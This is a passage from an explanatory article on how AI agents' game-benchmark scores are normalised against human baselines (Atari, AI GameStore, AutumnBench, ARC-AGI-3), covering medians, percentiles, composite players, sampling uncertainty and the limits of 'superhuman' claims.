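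In a game study, the harness would count as one of these methods, and ARC Prize's two official scores are an example of results under alternative conditions. But the standard covers only reporting quality, so a company could meet it by openly describing a badly mismatched comparison. When researchers know of a large mismatch, they should also estimate its effect, for example by having a few people play with the same pauses or text display as the model.

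## Which human number is reported, and what a score then means

To compare an agent with people, researchers have to reduce each game's human scores to one number. Suppose ten people score 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70, 90, 120, 170 and 900 on a game, and an agent scores 90. The agent's score is a tenth of the best player's but one and a half times the median.

| Human number | Value | Agent's score relative to it |
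|---|---|---|
| Mean | 150 | 60% |
| Median | 60 | 150% |
| 80th percentile | 120 | 75% |
| Best player | 900 | 10% |

### What each number describes

One exceptional player can raise the mean score a lot, and here eight of the ten people scored below it. The mean is more useful when players can only pass or fail, because it is then the success rate.

The median is the middle score, so it supports a claim about a typical participant. A score of 150% of the median doesn't mean the agent is one and a half times as skilled, since points may not rise in proportion to skill. Reporting how many people the agent beat, in this case six out of ten, is often clearer.

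About four-fifths of players score at or below the 80th percentile, so that score describes a strong player. The best score shows only that one person could reach it, and it tends to rise as more people play.

A composite player combines results from different people. Suppose three people play three games, and each scores 100 on a different game and 20 on the other two. Each person averages 47. A composite of the best score on each game averages 100, and a composite of the medians averages 20, although nobody in the group has either average. AI GameStore, AutumnBench and ARC-AGI-3 compare agents with composites, because they choose the human number separately for each game, problem or level.

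### The Atari score

Researchers were already dividing by a human score when they tested agents on Atari video games in the 2010s. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained an agent called DQN on 49 games and calculated its score on each one as

(agent − random) / (human − random)

where "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random. An agent that does no better than random play gets 0%, and one that equals the human gets 100%. The human was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours.

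In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock down a wall, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's human-normalised score was therefore 1,327%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) argued that earlier claims of superhuman performance might not be accurate, and proposed using human world records as the reference instead. With the Breakout record of 864 as the reference, DQN's score would be 46%. Both percentages are correct, but DQN was superhuman only in comparison with the tester.

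Subtracting the random score matters when random play earns points. If random play earns 20 points in a game with a human median of 100, an agent with 30 points gets 30% by simple division but 12.5% by the Atari formula. AI GameStore uses simple division, so it may slightly overstate how much the weakest models achieved. The correction matters less for ARC-AGI-3 because the ARC Prize Foundation aimed to accept only levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 tries, although it allowed some easier introductory levels.

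### AI GameStore's median

Ying and colleagues calculate a model's score on each game as

100 × model's score / human median

and then raise any result below 1 to 1 and lower any result above 10,000 to 10,000. To combine the 100 games, they use a geometric mean, which multiplies the 100 results together and takes the hundredth root. They chose it because scores relative to people can be heavily skewed. A model that scores 100 on 99 games and 10,000 on the other has an ordinary mean of 199 but a geometric mean of about 105, so one freak result hardly matters.

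Failures matter much more, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. The formula therefore sets a minimum score of 1 for each game. In early 2026 the best model scored 8.5, and the models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games. A model could get 8.5 by scoring nothing on 35 games and 27% of the human median on the other 65. With a minimum of 0.1, the same play would give 3.8, and an ordinary mean would give about 18. All three scores put the model far behind people, but the exact figure depends heavily on the formula.

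The example also shows why a geometric mean below 10 doesn't establish that a model scored below 10% on most games. This model scored well above 10% on 65 of the games. Ying and colleagues write in their abstract that the best models achieved less than 10% "on the majority of the games", but that claim needs evidence from the individual game scores.

Real people wouldn't necessarily score 100 by this method either. Someone who scores nothing on two of their ten games and 120% of the median on the other eight has a geometric mean of 46. The human score of 100 represents a hypothetical player who gets the median score on every game. Ying and colleagues could calculate the same geometric mean for each participant, which would show roughly how many people a model beats overall.

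These early results are out of date because GPT-5.6 Sol, using Han and colleagues' harness, has since beaten the human median on ten of the games.

### How uncertain a ten-player median is

The median for each AI GameStore game comes from about ten players, so it is only a rough estimate of the population median, the one researchers would get by testing everyone the sample is meant to represent.

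If there are exactly ten players and they are independent, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest score has a 97.9% chance of containing the population median. Each player is equally likely to score above or below the median, like a coin toss, and the range misses it only if at least nine of the ten fall on the same side. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences, and 22 of them have at least nine heads or at least nine tails, so the chance of a miss is 22/1,024, or 2.1%.

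In the opening example, the range for the population median runs from 20 to 170 points. The agent's 90 points are 150% of the sample median but could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 450% of the population median. Ten players aren't enough to show whether this agent scores above or below the typical person.

Ying and colleagues assigned the games at random, so unless they also balanced the number of players per game, about four of the 100 games would have had five players or fewer.

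The average over all 100 games is much more reliable than the comparison on any single game, because the errors partly cancel. If the errors were independent, averaging would shrink them about tenfold, compared with about threefold for a set of ten games. Averaging can't remove a bias that affects every game, such as recruiting too many keen gamers.

Researchers can estimate the combined uncertainty by resampling. They draw 106 people at random from the original 106, allowing repeats, then recalculate every median and the model's final score. After doing this thousands of times, they can report the range that contains 95% of the results. They should resample people rather than individual plays because each person affects the medians of ten games.

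### AutumnBench's 80th percentile

For each AutumnBench problem, Warrier and colleagues take the 80th percentile of about 20 attempts. They combine these results into a composite, which they call "human".

Two of the three types of problem are pass or fail. If five of 20 people solve one of these, their scores, ranked from worst to best, are 15 zeros followed by five ones. The 80th percentile falls at about the 16th score, which is a one, so the composite scores 100% on a problem that three-quarters of the participants failed. If only four people had solved it, the composite would have scored zero, or 20% under a rule many statistics programs use to interpolate between ranks.

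A result like this can easily change if researchers repeat the study. If the true success rate is 25%, a new group of 20 people has only a 59% chance of including at least five who solve the problem. The composite could therefore fall from 100% to almost zero without any change in people's ability.

Warrier and colleagues chose the 80th percentile to represent "the average engaged human" because they believed much of the variation came from differences in effort. Suppose they are right, and everyone who made an effort outscored everyone who didn't. The median engaged person is then at the 80th percentile only if 40% of the participants were engaged, since half of them would make up the top 20%. If 67.9% were engaged, which is the share of Prolific participants Douglas and colleagues classed as high quality, the median engaged person would be at the 66th percentile. The composite therefore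 probably represents a strong player rather than an average engaged one.

The composite scored 90.2% overall. If every problem were pass or fail, this would mean that at least a quarter of the people who tried them solved about nine problems in ten. It leaves the average success rate wide open. The average could be as low as 23%, if exactly five of 20 people solved each of those problems and nobody solved the rest. It could be as high as 92%, if everyone solved those problems and four of 20 people solved each of the others. (Partial credit on the problems about spotting a rule change would alter these limits somewhat.)

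Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model that Warrier and colleagues tested, averaged 39.9%. The best of their original five models, o3, averaged 27.5%. Opus 4.6 attempted each problem once, which gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of how often it succeeds. The human composite instead uses a score near the top of 20 attempts.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each pass-or-fail problem. With one attempt per problem, it would score about 40%. If researchers ran it 20 times on each problem and took the 80th-percentile result for each, it would score about 95%, above the human composite. A real model probably solves some problems almost every time and others never, so repeated runs would help it less. A model whose results never varied would still score 40%. Claude Opus 4.6 could be anywhere between these extremes, and finding out where would require more runs. The 50-point gap between 90.2%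 and 39.9% is therefore not a reliable measure of how much better people are.

A simpler and fairer comparison would use the mean human score, because the models' results are also means. Warrier and colleagues have the data to calculate it. They also have evidence that people explored the worlds better, triggering on average 92.5% of a world's conditional rules, compared with 82.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of the original five models by this measure. A human lead is plausible, but this 10-point gap is much smaller than the gap in test scores.

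Luck can also raise the composite. If 20 people guessed at random among six answers, at least five would be right 23% of the time, so their composite would average 23%, compared with 17% for a single guesser. Random events in 17 of the 43 worlds create similar opportunities for luck. Luck may partly explain why the composite outscored even a program with access to the games' source code, though that program's planning search was also quite limited.

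On AutumnBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.2% on the problems with six answers and 55.8% on the planning problems, where random play succeeded 40% of the time. The Atari formula would subtract the score expected from chance in each case. Several newer generations of models have come out since, so these results are weak evidence about any current gap between models and humans.

### ARC-AGI-3's squared score

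If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the agent takes *a* moves, the agent's efficiency is *h*/*a* and its score for the level is (*h*/*a*)². An agent that takes twice as many moves as the baseline has an efficiency of one half and scores 25%.

The Foundation squares the ratio to separate nearly human play from clearly wasteful play. In *ARC-AGI-3*, it argues that a score of 50% would be too generous for an agent that needs twice as many moves as the baseline. Taking the square root of a level's score recovers the ratio, so a score of 50% means the agent used about 1.4 times as many moves as the baseline, and a score of 1% means it used ten times as many.

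ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps the score for each level at 115%, which an agent reaches by using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores up to 132%, but the paper's text also gives 115% as the maximum.

Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. An unfinished level scores zero. The game score is the weighted average of the level scores, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent finished. The total score is the average of the game scores.

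The score combines finishing a game with playing it efficiently, so an agent that completes a game can score lower than one that doesn't. In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. An agent that finishes every level in twice the baseline number of moves scores 25%.

An agent can also score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level. If it scores 115% on each of the first five levels, it can take up to 26% more moves than the baseline on the sixth and still score 100% for the game. The ARC Prize Foundation describes a perfect score as matching or beating median efficiency on every level, but its formula is less strict. GPT-6 Astra scored as high as 99.9%, and the foundation reports that it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

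### From the second-best player to the upper median

The Foundation originally used the second-best player on each level as its baseline. In April 2026 it switched to the upper median. It now ranks players from fewest moves to most and uses the middle player or, when the number of players is even, the one of the middle two who used more moves.

Suppose five people finish a level in 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60 moves, and an agent takes 40. Under the old rule the baseline was 15, so the agent would have scored (15/40)², or 14%. Under the new rule the baseline is 20, so the same 40 moves score (20/40)², or 25%.

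The Foundation changed the baseline from the second-best person's result to the middle person's, mainly to reduce the effect of luck. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know which route was shortest. If they guessed wrong, they could no longer finish in the minimum number of moves, however well they played afterwards. Lucky guesses affect the middle person's result less than the second-best person's.

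It also raised the cap from 100% to 115%. Under the old cap, a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on all levels but one would still score less than 100% for the game. The Foundation reports that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point, although the effect on a single level can be much larger, as the example shows.

### Only people who finish are ranked

The upper median describes only the people who finished the level. If the five people in the example came from a group of ten, the middle finisher ranked third out of ten. The median of the whole group would depend on someone who never finished, so it couldn't be a number of moves.

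This can lower the agent's score when people do worse. Suppose the two slowest finishers had given up instead. The remaining results would be 12, 15 and 20, so the baseline would fall from 20 to 15, and the agent's score would drop from 25% to 14%.

The problem is greatest on the final levels, which have the most weight and the fewest finishers. In the public game sp80, only two of 12 plays reached the end, so the slower of those two sets the baseline for the last level. ARC Prize's documentation calls the upper median "typical proficient human performance", which is more accurate than calling it the median human.

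Baselines from a few finishers are also uncertain. With five finishers, the range from the fastest to the slowest has a 94% chance of containing the median of all potential finishers. In the example, that range is 12 to 60 moves, so the agent's 40 moves could score anything from 9% to the cap of 115%. Averaging over many levels makes the total score much more stable, but it can't correct for leaving out everyone who got stuck.

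### Solvable does not mean usually solved

The Foundation's claim that ARC-AGI-3 is "100% solvable by humans" requires only two complete solves per game. Of the 342 public plays, 145 (42%) were complete solves. One game, lp85, supplied 54 of the plays. Excluding that game raises the rate to 45%, as does weighting each game equally.

The rates vary widely. All ten players solved r11l, but only two of 14 solved bp35. Just six of the 25 games had a success rate above 50%, and another four were at exactly 50%. A typical participant therefore failed most of the games, although every game was solved by someone.

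The average participant would also score well below 100% on the benchmark's own scale. Five of the public games have exactly ten plays, and the Foundation has published how many levels each player completed. So many of those players didn't finish that their scores would average at most 67%, and less unless every finisher was at least as efficient as the baseline. This estimate covers only five games, and the Foundation could improve it by publishing the average human score on both the public and private sets.

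### The latest ARC-AGI-3 scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model on the official ranking scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and up to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so some of ARC Prize's first figures may have changed.

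In December, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported the following scores for newer models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The ranking of the models depends on the harness. Fable leads with the Standard harness, but Astra has the highest reported score overall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the earlier Astra model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%. That word is reasonable for a score near the top of the scale, but it applies only to the Provider Adapter.

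The total can't exceed 100%, so it also can't show how far ahead of people an agent is. An agent that beats the baseline slightly and one that uses half as many moves can both get 100%. Researchers who want to compare them need to report the number of moves as well.

### What "human-level" and "superhuman" can claim

Anyone who claims that an agent is human-level or superhuman should state which human number the claim is based on. The claims below apply only to the tested games and to people like the participants.

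| Human number | What "human-level" can mean | What "superhuman" can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | Succeeds as often as the average participant | Succeeds more often than the average participant |
| Median score on one game | Matches a typical participant | Beats at least half of the participants |
| 80th percentile on one game | Matches a strong participant | Beats about four-fifths of the participants |
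| Best first-time player | Matches the best person tested | Beats everyone tested, but perhaps not a practised player |
| World record | Matches the best recorded human play | Beats the best recorded human play |

Calling an agent "superhuman" is misleading if it has only beaten the median human score, because nearly half of the participants may still be better. "Above the human median" is clearer. "Superhuman" is easier to defend when an agent beats the best of many practised players, as chess programs do.

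Comparisons with composite players require more caution. An agent that beats AI GameStore's overall human score of 100 has done better than a composite with a median result on every game. It may still be below the median on many games, and it may not have beaten half of the participants overall. An agent that matches AutumnBench's 90.2% has matched a composite that can get full marks where only a quarter of people succeed. Matching that score would be strong evidence of human-level performance, but an agent that falls short could still be better than the average participant.

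On ARC-AGI-3, a score of 100% means an agent finished every level and was, overall, at least about as efficient as the middle finishers. Few first-time players could do that across a whole set of games, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% supports the claim that it outperforms a typical first-time player when it can keep its reasoning between moves. It doesn't show that the model beats the best people. The Foundation also records the fewest moves any first-time player needed on each level, and estimates the fewest a player who already knew the rules would need. Comparing Astra's moves with the recorded minimums would show whether it beats a composite of the best first-time players, and comparing them with the estimates would show how close it comes to expert play.
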